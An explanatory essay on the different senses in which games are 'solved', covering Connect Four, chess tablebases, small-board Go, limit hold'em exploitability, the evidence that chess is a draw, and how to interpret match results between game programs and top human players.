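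Connect Four shows how hard it can be to date a strong solution. Players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six high, and try to line up four of their own. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved the game in 1988, within about two weeks of each other. The first player wins by starting in the centre. In 1995 John Tromp published a database of every position after eight moves. A program can solve any later position by search within seconds, so Tromp's database already allowed perfect play from any position.

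In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) produced a complete look-up table for the game in 47 hours, using one core of an ordinary desktop processor and 128 gigabytes of memory. Many researchers had thought such a table was out of reach, and one 2014 estimate was that it would take 93 days on a machine with 192 gigabytes of memory. The table takes up 89.6 gigabytes and covers about 4.5 trillion positions.

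Böck managed this by handling whole sets of positions at once. The program describes each position by the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a disc in a particular cell belongs to the first player. It stores a set of positions as a branching diagram of these questions, and wherever two branches continue identically, it keeps only one copy. It can then work backwards from full boards, finding all the wins, draws and losses at each stage without visiting the positions individually. Böck also needed a more compact way to describe the board, because 128 gigabytes was not enough with the usual description.

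Connect Four was strongly solved in 1995 if a few seconds of searching is allowed, and in 2025 if the answer must come straight from a table. Allis's definition allows the search, so 1995 is the better date. But a forecaster who predicted in 1990 when the game would be "strongly solved", without specifying which sense they meant, could have defended either date, despite the 30-year gap.

### Between a weak and a strong solution

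A program with only a weak solution can fail to beat an opponent who is in a losing position. A strong solution prevents this, but it must also cover absurd positions in which both players have blundered repeatedly.

Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, proposes a grade between weak and strong. A game is semi-strongly solved when perfect play is available in every position that can arise while at least one player has made no mistakes, whatever the other player does. A program with such a solution makes no mistakes, so it always stays within the covered positions, and it takes advantage of every losing blunder by its opponent. The solution doesn't cover positions that can arise only after both players have made mistakes.

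Takizawa counted how many positions each grade requires for two games:

| Game | Weak | Semi-strong | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 96 million | 499 million | 4.53 trillion |
| Othello on a 6 × 6 board | 1.34 billion | 43.0 billion | more than 4.47 trillion |

The last figure covers only positions with up to 25 discs, because the storage ran out. For Connect Four, the semi-strong solution is 9,074 times smaller than the strong one and only about five times larger than the weak one. This is close to a best case, because Takizawa used Böck's table to try the best moves first, and someone solving a new game would have no such table. The Othello figures also leave out the extra searching needed to choose each first move. Still, most of the saving comes from ignoring positions where both sides have erred, which doesn't require knowing the answers beforehand.

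The count includes the positions needed to check the solution as well as those needed to play it. For 6 × 6 Othello, a program can play from a table of 97 million positions, and the other 99.8% are needed only to verify the table. Playing perfectly may therefore take far less data than proving that the play is perfect.

Even a program with a strong solution can play disappointingly. Nine men's morris, in which players form lines of three to remove the opponent's stones, is a draw with perfect play. Ralph Gasser, who solved it in the 1990s, noticed that a program using the database of solved positions often drew against beginners. The database marks all drawn positions as equal, including those where one player is a single mistake away from losing. The program therefore doesn't favor drawn positions that are difficult for its opponent, and it may enter ones that would be difficult for any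 other player in its place.

Gévay and Danner respond by dividing draws into better and worse ones and passing these finer values back through the database along with wins and losses. They call a game ultra-strongly solved when the program has an improved chance of beating an imperfect opponent. This grade is useful but differs in kind from the others, because nobody can prove how often an unspecified opponent will go wrong, and the definition sets no minimum for the improvement. They compare their program with one that picks at random among the perfect moves, which is an easy standard to beat.

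### Chess with eight pieces

For chess, the only perfect strategies available are endgame databases, which strongly solve the game for positions with few enough pieces, counting kings and pawns. The complete seven-piece set covers about 424 trillion positions, according to a reader's comment under Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that the first public version took up about 140 terabytes in 2012 and that a better format reduced this to just over 18. Each extra piece has multiplied the storage by more than 100, so a full eight-piece set in the same format would need at least 1,800 terabytes.

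Nobody has built the full set of eight-piece tables, but a large part of it became public in February 2026, when Lichess, a free chess website, put online 63 tebibytes of tables made by the physicist Marc Bourzutschky. According to Lichess' *Op1*, they cover a large share of the eight-piece positions that matter in practice. Ajedrecista (2026) explains in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* that the tables are only for positions with an opposing pair, meaning a white pawn and a black pawn that face each other on the same file. These pawns have few squares available, so a computer can fix them in place and solve for the other six pieces using less than 83 gigabytes of working memory. In the same thread, syzygy (2026) says work on nine-piece tables with two opposing pairs is under way.

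Reports of "eight-piece chess" in 2026 therefore cover only part of an unfinished stage, and they don't cover the opening position. In checkers, forced captures lead most games to positions in the databases, whereas chess players can usually decline an exchange and keep their pieces on the board, so a forward search in chess would have to go much further to reach a position in the tables.

### Small Go boards, and a rule that changes the answer

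Go players have solved boards of up to 30 points; a full board has 361. The results depend on how the rules deal with repetition. Two players can sometimes capture and recapture a single stone indefinitely, which is called ko. The basic ko rule forbids recapturing immediately. Many rule sets also forbid playing a stone that would recreate any earlier position of the whole board, a rule called positional superko.

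Most of the earlier solutions used basic ko with some special conventions, because superko makes solving much harder. Normally, a program that has solved a position can reuse the result whenever that position recurs. Under superko, the legal moves also depend on the earlier positions in the game, so a position that is a win when reached one way may not be a win when reached another way.

Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found a way to recover most of these savings. Suppose a program has proved that Black wins from some position, and then reaches that position by a new route. If a White move would now recreate an earlier board, that move is illegal and White has one fewer option. The proof can fail only if Black needs to recreate an earlier board, White has gained a move that was illegal on the original route, or earlier captures interfere with territory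 that the proof counts as safe. The program can check for all three quickly. Without the check, solving the 3 × 7 board took 664 billion steps instead of 112 million.

With this method, they solved 5 × 5 Go in 16 minutes, while the previous program took more than five hours, though on slower hardware. Black wins the entire board. They also found values for 23 other boards, 11 of which nobody had solved under any rules. A value in Go is a margin in points, so each one usually requires a proof that Black can win by at least that much and another that Black can't win by more, just as a draw in checkers requires two proofs.

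On a 4 × 7 board, Black captures everything and wins by 28 points under the older conventions, but wins by only 12 under superko. Kharma and Schintke replayed the published line of perfect play and found the move where it fails under superko because White has a better reply. That reply leads to a fight in which White captures a stone and Black wants to recapture. Under the older conventions, Black can pass, which lifts the ban on recapturing, and then retake and kill White's group. Under superko, retaking is still illegal after a pass because it would recreate an earlier board. Black's other moves would all endanger Black's own group, so both players pass and White's group survives. Black can win by only 3 points after White's reply, so Black has to play differently earlier to win by 12.

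Both calculations are correct, but they solve slightly different games with the same name. Gévay and Danner found a larger effect of the same kind in the nine men's morris family, where the standard game is a draw but Morabaraba, played with twelve stones each and some extra lines on the board, is a win for the first player. The question "Has anyone solved 4 × 7 Go?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rules.

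Kharma and Schintke published their program and the commands for every run. They point out that the earlier solutions of empty Go boards came without the programs that produced them, so nobody can rerun the programs. Their own results are still not a proof that an outsider could check without trusting the program.

They describe the 6 × 6 board as beyond reach without a qualitative advance, but their own figures look more hopeful. The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added, and the proofs for 5 × 6, which has six points fewer, took about 19 hours on one large machine. That suggests 6 × 6 would take between eleven weeks and a little over two years on the same machine, if the calculation still fits in memory, which is much less time than the checkers team spent.

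### If nobody can memorize the solution

One objection is that such solutions don't change the game for human players. Nobody can memorize ten million positions, let alone 39 trillion, so a checkers player faces the same difficulties at the board as before 2007. The Checker Maven's *Checkers Has Been Solved* (2007), written for players, remarked drily that anyone with a very powerful computer, an enormous database and some sophisticated code could now draw every game.

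The objection is stronger for tournament checkers. Players find the standard opening dull, so they choose the first three moves of each game at random from about 300 openings. Many of these duplicate one another, and the proof needed only 19, because the rest could not affect the value of the starting position. A tournament player may well have to start from an opening the proof doesn't cover. The proof also revealed little that experts had missed. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared its main lines with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the analysis.

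Having the exact answers can make little difference even to a machine. In the forum thread about chess tables, one member posted the results of 50,000 very fast games between two copies of Stockfish, a leading chess program, one of which could consult a six-piece database. The copy without the database scored 49.82%, which is within the margin of error of an even result. Stockfish either already played these endings well enough without the database or rarely reached them.

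All this is good evidence that a game can remain a contest between people after it is solved. The word "solved" still applies, because it describes what someone can compute, not what a player can remember. If memory were the test, whether a game was solved would depend on who was playing it. The 21-stone game would be solved for an adult who knows the multiple-of-4 rule but not for a child who doesn't.

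The objection also assumes that players can rely only on memory. Lichess offers its chess tables on the board where members review their games, so a player can find out afterwards exactly which move threw away a win. In correspondence checkers, where players have days to think about each move, an opponent who secretly consulted the Alberta program would never have to lose.

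## Close enough to perfect: poker, and the case for calling chess a draw

A program that has weakly solved checkers never loses from the opening position. No poker program can match that, because even a perfect player sometimes gets bad cards and loses. In a game of chance, perfect play only secures a certain average result over many hands. If another strategy's average is so close that nobody could tell the two apart in a lifetime of play, there is a good case for treating the game as solved. The solutions of checkers and Othello aren't completely certain either, because they rest on long computations that could contain an error.

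This case depends on being able to measure the remaining error. Researchers can calculate it for one form of two-player poker but not for chess, though many people already say chess is "practically" a draw.

### Why hidden cards change what perfect play means

Backward induction finds the best move in a position by comparing the positions it leads to. When players can't see each other's cards, the best move also depends on how the opponent plays each hand they might hold. A simplified version of Harold Kuhn's 1950 three-card poker game shows the difficulty.

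Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ben always has a queen. Ann gets a king or a jack with equal chance, and only she can see which. She can bet one more chip or show her card at once, in which case the higher card takes the pot. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose his first chip, or call by adding a second chip, and then the higher card wins.

Ann should always bet with a king, because she gains one chip if Ben folds and two if he calls. With a jack she has to decide how often to bluff. If she never bluffs, Ben can fold whenever she bets, so she wins one chip with each king, loses one with each jack, and breaks even. If she always bluffs, Ben can call every time, and she breaks even again. But if she bluffs with one jack in three, she gains a third of a chip per hand on average, whatever Ben does. Ben can hold her to that amount by calling two bets in three.

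These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same average result, called the game value. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the game value on average against any opponent. Such strategies generally involve random choices, as Müller illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. Ann could tell Ben how often she bluffs, and he still wouldn't know which of her bets were bluffs.

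Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. It is the average amount by which the strategy's result falls below the game value against an opponent who knows the strategy completely and plays the best reply. Never bluffing has an exploitability of a third of a chip per hand. If Ann bluffs with 30% of her jacks, Ben's best reply is always to fold, which holds her to 0.3 chips per hand, so her exploitability is a thirtieth of a chip per hand.

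Allis's grades are also harder to apply to games with hidden cards. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) point out in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that a strong solution isn't well defined in these games, because a position in the middle of a hand has no single value. For example, once Ann has bet, Ben's prospects depend on how often she bluffs, which he can't tell from what's on the table.

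### How a program approached perfect poker

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, shares up to five face-up cards with the opponent, and bets over several rounds. The limit version fixes the bet sizes and the number of raises. With two players, it is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. It has about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ possible states, fewer than checkers, but programs took longer to master it. Polaris, the first program to win a meaningful match against professionals, did so 17 years after Chinook first won a game against Tinsley.

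A program can't list all the strategies and compare them. Even Leduc hold'em, a six-card test game with only 288 decision points, has more than 10⁸⁶ strategies that don't involve chance. Bowling and colleagues instead used counterfactual regret minimization, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself. At every decision point, the program keeps a running total of how much better each option would have done than the strategy it was following. In the next round, it chooses among the options with positive totals, picking each with probability proportional to its total.

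Suppose Ann and Ben learn this way. Ann always bets with a king, and they begin by making every other choice at random. When Ann has a jack, bluffing loses her half a chip on average and giving up loses her a whole one, so in the second round she always bluffs. Ben finds that calling did better than folding, so he always calls. Each bluff now loses Ann two chips, and in the third round she bluffs with only one jack in five. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages over all the rounds approach an equilibrium.

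The "one in five" comes from CFR+, the variant that Bowling and colleagues used, which resets any negative total to zero. In the older version, giving up would keep its total of minus a quarter of a chip from the first round, and Ann would bluff with one jack in four. Negative totals can grow large in a long calculation, and the older version may then take many rounds to return to an option that has become useful, while CFR+ returns to it immediately.

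The full game has about 1.4 × 10¹³ decision points, even after the program merges those that differ only by symmetries such as swapping suits. The running totals and strategy would have filled 262 terabytes, but Bowling and colleagues compressed them to less than 11. They divided the game into 110,565 parts and spread these over 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. They ran 1,579 rounds in 68.5 days, using 900 core-years. Their final program, Cepheus, plays the strategy from the last round because the average of all the rounds was more exploitable.

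They then calculated the best possible strategy against Cepheus over the whole game, which would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of stakes, so if it is $10, that strategy would win about one cent per hand.

The same calculation proves that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Nobody knows the exact figure, so by a strict reading of Allis's definitions the game isn't even ultra-weakly solved, although a nearly perfect strategy for it exists.

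Players also learned more from the strategy than from the checkers proof. Many strong players make the last permitted raise in the first round of betting with a wide range of hands. Cepheus almost never does so as the dealer, even with two aces. When it isn't the dealer, it also plays more hands than most people.

### A lifetime at the table

Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved if a lifetime of play couldn't show, at 95% confidence, that the strategy is imperfect. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

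200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

This player knows Cepheus's entire strategy and always makes the best reply. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Luck partly cancels out over many hands, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of hands. Over 61,320,000 hands, it is 5 × √61,320,000, or about 39,000 big blinds.

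If Cepheus were perfect, an opponent would finish more than 1.64 standard deviations (about 64,200 big blinds) ahead only one time in 20. Dividing by the number of hands gives a threshold of 0.00105 big blinds per hand, which Bowling and colleagues round down to one thousandth. Cepheus's exploitability is 0.000986 big blinds per hand, so its perfect opponent can expect to finish about 60,500 big blinds ahead, just short of the 64,200 needed for the test.

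The test is less demanding than it sounds. An opponent who expects to win 60,500 big blinds has about a 46% chance of winning more than 64,200, so this imaginary player would expose Cepheus's imperfection almost half the time. Ten such players combining their records would almost certainly expose it. The choices of one lifetime and 95% confidence are arbitrary, and a stricter test would have required a longer computation.

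But no human could play the best reply for 61 million hands without a mistake, so the threshold seems adequate for human purposes. The calculated exploitability of 0.986 thousandths doesn't depend on the threshold, so anyone who prefers a different one can compare it with the same figure. A forecasting question about a game like this should therefore specify the maximum acceptable error. Otherwise, "essentially solved" could become true because someone chose a looser threshold.

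### Close matches can hide large errors

Match results are a poor substitute for calculating exploitability. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) played Cepheus against older programs whose exploitability they could also calculate. Hyperborean was the University of Alberta's entry in the annual computer poker competition. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

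| Program | Loss to a perfect opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750, the average of the two forced bets. An opponent who knew Hyperborean 2009 completely could win more than half that amount from it, yet it lost only 19 to the nearly perfect Cepheus. That was slightly better than the 2008 version did, although the 2009 version was much more exploitable. An equilibrium strategy profits only from mistakes that happen to lose chips against it, because it isn't designed to target an opponent's weaknesses. A program can therefore have a serious flaw that never shows up in the match.

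Human players lost by more. Bowling and colleagues put Cepheus online, and visitors played over 3.5 million hands against it in two years. To separate skill from luck, they ranked the regular players by their results in half of their hands and measured their losses in the other half. The top fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while professionals commonly aim to win 50 thousandths from weaker opponents. This is good evidence that Cepheus is superhuman, but many of the older programs would probably also have beaten these players comfortably. Only the exploitability calculation shows how much better Cepheus is than Hyperborean 2009.

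### Larger bets and more players

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, so there are vastly more possible situations than in limit hold'em. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues) presents a program that reached expert level with two players, and in January 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. But nobody has a bound for the full no-limit game comparable to the one for Cepheus, because finding the best reply to a strategy takes too much computation. Strong no-limit programs also work out much of their strategy during the hand, so there isn't a finished table of moves to check. The same obstacle arises in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

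With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium would give less protection. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays each of the others one chip. If all three match, nobody pays. One equilibrium is for everyone to toss a coin, which gives each player an average of zero. Another is for everyone to show heads, since anyone who switched would pay two chips.

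Now suppose that Cal tosses a coin while Ann and Ben always show heads. Cal pays two chips half the time, so he loses one chip per round on average. He is following a strategy from one equilibrium, while they are following strategies from another. Ann and Ben needn't have colluded, although collusion would have the same effect. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the game's value on average.

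In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, but no equilibrium calculation could have guaranteed that it wouldn't lose to a different group. A question about when poker will be "solved" therefore needs to specify the number of players and the betting rules, and for six players it also needs a different definition of "solved".

### The evidence that chess is a draw

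People suspected that chess was a draw with perfect play long before good players usually drew. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that all experts had come to accept this. Yet three-quarters of the games in the 1886 match that won him the title had a winner, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). In Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches, fewer than a quarter of the slow games had a winner.

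Correspondence chess offers better evidence. Players may use computers freely and can spend days or weeks on a move, so their games are probably closer to perfect play than those people play at the board. The table combines figures from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) with the latest result from the international federation (ICCF), in its *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

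| World championship final | Years | Draws | Games | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 22 | 85 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 52 | 120 | 43.3% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 71 | 105 | 67.6% |
| 26th | 2010–15 | 112 | 136 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 127 | 136 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 121 | 136 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 119 | 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 126 | 136 | 92.6% |

The last two rates make chess look more decisive than it was. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 games, nearly all of them by forfeit, The Spectator suggests. One of the champion's two wins came when an opponent apparently entered the wrong move. The Spectator left such games out and counted one ordinary win in 120 games. CCLA's totals leave room for two more, which would still be very few.

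In the 33rd final, all ten wins came from the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The other players drew all their games against one another, and ten players now share the title.

White won 43.5% of games in the first final and 5.1% in the 32nd. Black's share fell from 30.6% to 7.4%, and most of Black's wins in the 32nd came against the player who lost 13 games. If White had a winning strategy within reach of these players, we would expect White to win more often as play improved. The decline in wins for both sides is consistent with the opening position being a draw and most wins coming from mistakes.

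Matches between chess programs, usually called engines, also suggest that chess is a draw. According to The Spectator, engines starting from the normal position would produce an even smaller share of wins than Carlsen's matches. The organizers of the Top Chess Engine Championship therefore make them start from risky, unbalanced positions. Two engines commonly play each position twice, once with each colour. If the position is too even, both games end in draws. If one side is winning easily, each engine wins with that side and the score is again level. The most useful positions are near the boundary between a draw and a win, where the stronger engine can win with the better side and still draw with the worse one.

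As a result, the draw rate in such an event depends heavily on which openings the organizers choose, and it can't be used to estimate the draw rate in ordinary chess. A tournament with 60% draws wouldn't count against the view that chess is a draw, because the engines didn't start from the normal position. The need for such openings supports that view. If strong engines rarely beat each other unless one side starts with a substantial advantage, White's advantage from moving first is probably too small to win.

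### Why many draws don't make a proof

Even 126 draws in a row leave room for doubt. If the games were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true win rate of slightly over 2%. But the games weren't independent, because the players rely on much the same tools. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, lists two leading engines, Stockfish and Leela, along with shared databases that record earlier computer analysis and evaluate opening moves. If all of these undervalue the same winning plan, nobody may ever try it, and another thousand games would add little information.

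Edwards gives a small-scale example of such a shared error. In one of his earlier games, the engines of the time recommended a line that left White a pawn ahead, but Black could block the remaining pawns and draw easily. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a winning endgame, too many moves ahead for the engines to detect. Two players who trusted those engines would probably have drawn, and their game would have looked like further evidence that the position was level.

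Engines have improved greatly since then. When Edwards checked his old correspondence games with newer engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. That is a reason to trust today's analysis more, though it too could look poor in a decade. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, thought that engines were still weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked. His attempt to exploit this in the 32nd final ended in a draw, so the weakness may not be large enough to matter.

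That game also shows how the answer could depend on the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards believed he could force a key concession from his opponent, but it would take more than 50 such moves, so he had to choose another plan. Nobody has proved that his original plan would have won. Still, chess could in principle be a draw with the rule and a win without it, just as the value of 4 × 7 Go depends on the rule about repetition.

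Solved games give some support to expert opinion. Strong players were right that checkers is a draw, and Takizawa's predictions for Othello were all correct. But Müller mentions that solving small Go boards exposed several mistakes in earlier human analysis. He also lists results for Amazons, a game in which pieces move like chess queens and block a square after each move. The first player wins on 4 × 5, 5 × 4, 5 × 5, 4 × 6, 5 × 6 and 4 × 7 boards, but the second player wins on 6 × 4, so anyone who extended the pattern from the other boards would have got 6 × 4 wrong.

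Given this evidence, a forecaster could reasonably put the probability that chess is a draw well above 95%. The remaining doubt is mostly that the engines might share an error, and more games of the same kind would do little to reduce that doubt. A search by engines built on very different principles would be a better test.

"Practically a draw" can also mean that some engine already plays well enough never to lose. That is a separate claim and much harder to support. Cepheus's mistakes are spread over many hands and lose very little on average. In chess, a single mistake can lose the whole game, and if an engine always replies the same way, an opponent who finds a winning line can repeat it every time. The engine's exploitability could therefore be zero or half a point per game, and no one can calculate which. The lifetime test doesn't help either, because it assumes a perfect opponent.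 Today's engines would easily pass a version of the test against human champions, but a program as exploitable as Hyperborean 2009 might have passed a similar test at poker.

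## Beating the best human players: what a match shows

Nobody can prove that a chess engine plays perfectly, but no human champion expects to beat one. Most people only want to know when a program became better than any person at a game, and enough matches between the program and a strong human can answer that without a proof.

Beating the best human players arguably also matters more than solving a game. The 2007 proof that checkers is a draw gave players little they could use. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, proved nothing about Go, but it changed how professionals study. Park Jung-sang, a professional player and commentator, told The Korea Times that people had kept improving by constantly training with AI.

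Journalists also describe these matches as losses for humanity. After a program beat the leading human player at Stratego, Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* called the game one of the last human refuges, and Chip.pl (2026) wrote that the last bastion of human ability in games had fallen. Chip.pl's claim was premature, because Clubic lists two games in which programs have yet to beat the best players. In bridge, a program has beaten world champions only in a version without the bidding, and in the negotiation game Diplomacy, Meta's program Cicero reached the top 10% of an online league.

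The difficulty with this criterion is that "beaten" can refer to at least five events:

- A program wins one game against a leading player. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and then lost the match 4–2.
- A program wins a match, as Deep Blue did against Kasparov in 1997.
- A program takes a world title, as Chinook did at checkers in 1994.
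- A program can expect to win every game against humans on even terms. According to Chosun Online, no Go professional now thinks they can beat the best programs.
- A program wins even after giving the human a head start, such as extra stones on the board in Go.

In chess, a computer first beat the reigning world champion in a game at standard time controls only 15 months before one first beat him in a match, but world champions were still drawing matches against chess programs in 2002 and 2003. A forecaster who predicted that machines would "beat the best humans" at chess by 1998 was therefore right only if they meant winning a match rather than winning every game.

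The order isn't strict, either. Chinook won its title without winning a match against the champion, and a program that can give champions a head start may still lose on even terms to an amateur who has found a particular weakness, as has happened with some Go programs.

### Checkers, Othello, chess and Go

Marion Tinsley had lost only a handful of games in about forty years when he played Chinook in London in 1992. He won four games, lost two and drew 33. Tinsley's illness cut short their second match, in Boston in 1994, after six draws. Chinook became the man-machine world champion without winning a game in that match. The checkers federations had created the title because they wouldn't let a program compete for the ordinary one. Tinsley died in 1995.

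The Othello result was much harder to dispute. In August 1997, Michael Buro's program Logistello won all six games of a match against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami.

The chess match was closer. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov asked for a rematch, but IBM declined and retired the machine. That version of Deep Blue played him only in those six games.

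AlphaGo played Lee Sedol without a handicap in Seoul in March 2016. It won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017.

### How researchers justified "superhuman" at Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Both players can see where all the pieces are, but they learn what an opponent's piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program that learned the game by playing about 160 million games against itself.

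Before each move, the program uses a neural network to sample many possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. It plays each candidate move forward under these possibilities for up to 40 moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are. It then raises the probability of the better moves and picks one at random according to the new probabilities. If it always played the move that looked best, an opponent could work out its pieces from how they moved.

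Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos over 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. The program won 15, lost one and drew four. The match took place online with standard time limits and was spread over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

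The paper gives several reasons for calling this result superhuman. Niemeijer is the most decorated player in the game's history, and nobody had won by such a margin at the highest level. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, said that margins between top players are very thin because everyone has to take risks. Niemeijer also knew that Ataraxos would keep the same strategy throughout, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, while the program couldn't adjust to him. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

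The researchers then took Ataraxos to the 2025 world championship, where anyone attending could play it. It won 38 of 40 games and lost two. Infobae reported 39 wins against top-level players, but the paper gives 38 and describes the opponents only as people at the event.

The match is strong evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman, if "superhuman" means being expected to outscore the best humans over many games. Niemeijer is about as good an opponent as anyone could find, and the conditions favored him. The main weakness is that almost all of the evidence about play at the very top comes from one person, and another champion's style might have troubled the program more. Ataraxos can also be beaten, since Niemeijer won a game. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an online archive by the researchers, has recordings of all 20 games.

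Even the date of this event depends on whether one counts the match or the paper. According to Clubic, the match took place in July 2025 and *Nature* published the paper in its issue of 1 October 2026. Chip.pl asked why the world had to wait until 2026, but the champion had lost more than a year before the paper appeared.

### Turning a score into a rating gap

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, converts a score into a difference in strength. Count each draw as half a point, and let *s* be the player's share of the points. The rating gap is then

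400 × log₁₀(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*))

The Elo gap implied by a match score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two sides' points. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, which gives a gap of about 58 Elo points. AlphaGo's 4–1 win gives 241, and Ataraxos's score of 17 points to 3 gives 301. Logistello's 6–0 win gives no figure because the formula would divide by zero.

These figures are less precise than they look, so the table adds the range of rating gaps compatible with each result at 95% confidence. The ranges are calculated with a standard formula, the Wilson interval, and rounded to the nearest ten. The formula doesn't account for draws making a match less random, so the ranges for Deep Blue and Ataraxos are somewhat too wide. The last two rows come from *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Straka, Lisý and Schmid tested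 their program for an online strategy game against the two strongest human players.

| Program and opponent | Wins–losses–draws | Score | Elo gap | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo v. Lee | 4–1–0 | 80% | 241 | −90 to 570 |
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov | 2–1–3 | 58% | 58 | −200 to 320 |
| Logistello v. Murakami | 6–0–0 | 100% | none | 80 or more |
| Ataraxos v. Niemeijer | 15–1–4 | 85% | 301 | 100 to 500 |
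| Generals.io program v. one top player | 32–18–0 | 64% | 100 | 0 to 200 |
| Generals.io program v. the other | 189–67–0 | 74% | 180 | 130 to 230 |

The ranges for Deep Blue and AlphaGo both include negative numbers, so on the match score alone, the human could have been the stronger player.

Two equal players could also produce such a result by luck. If half their games are drawn, each game is like tossing two coins, with half a point for each head. A six-game match is then 12 tosses, and a player exactly as good as Kasparov would have a 39% chance of getting at least seven heads, which equals Deep Blue's 3.5 points. With no draws, an equal player would win at least four of five games 19% of the time, and all six games of a six-game match once in 64 attempts.

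Leaving out draws, a player equal to Niemeijer would have to win at least 15 of 16 games to match Ataraxos's result. There are 65,536 ways for 16 games to turn out, and 17 of them include at least 15 wins, so the chance is about one in 3,900. Sokota and colleagues report the same probability but warn that the calculation treats the games as independent, which they weren't because Niemeijer was adapting. This probably doesn't weaken their conclusion much, since adapting should have helped Niemeijer.

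Nobody seriously doubts now that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee. Most of that confidence comes from what AlphaGo and its successors did later.

### How long a series would have to be

Deep Blue would have had to keep scoring 58% for about 70 games to rule out luck at the usual 95% level, if half the games were still draws. With no draws, it would have needed about 140 games.

Measuring the size of the gap takes longer. Estimating it to within 50 Elo points takes about 190 games when the players are equal, 290 when one scores 80%, and 360 when one scores 85%. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many games. The 256-game series at Generals.io was about long enough for a 50-point margin. At the pace of Niemeijer's match, 360 games of Stratego would take more than a year.

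By then Niemeijer might be a noticeably different player. A long series against a fixed program gives the human time to learn, so the gap being measured changes along the way. This can help if the aim is to find out whether the program has weaknesses. In Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, Niemeijer played 50 games against a version of Ataraxos that didn't search ahead, and lost 21–26 with three draws. That result alone is weak evidence that the program was better. He then played 50 games against the full version, already knowing how it usually set up its pieces, and lost 14–31 with five draws.

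### What a rating gap leaves out

An Elo gap depends on who the opponents were. Google DeepMind (2022) announced that its Stratego program DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on the Gravon website. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games, or 84%, almost the same as Ataraxos's score against Niemeijer. But Sokota and colleagues point out that most of the strong players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. Sokota and colleagues have an interest in making DeepNash's result look weaker, but a later result supports them. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

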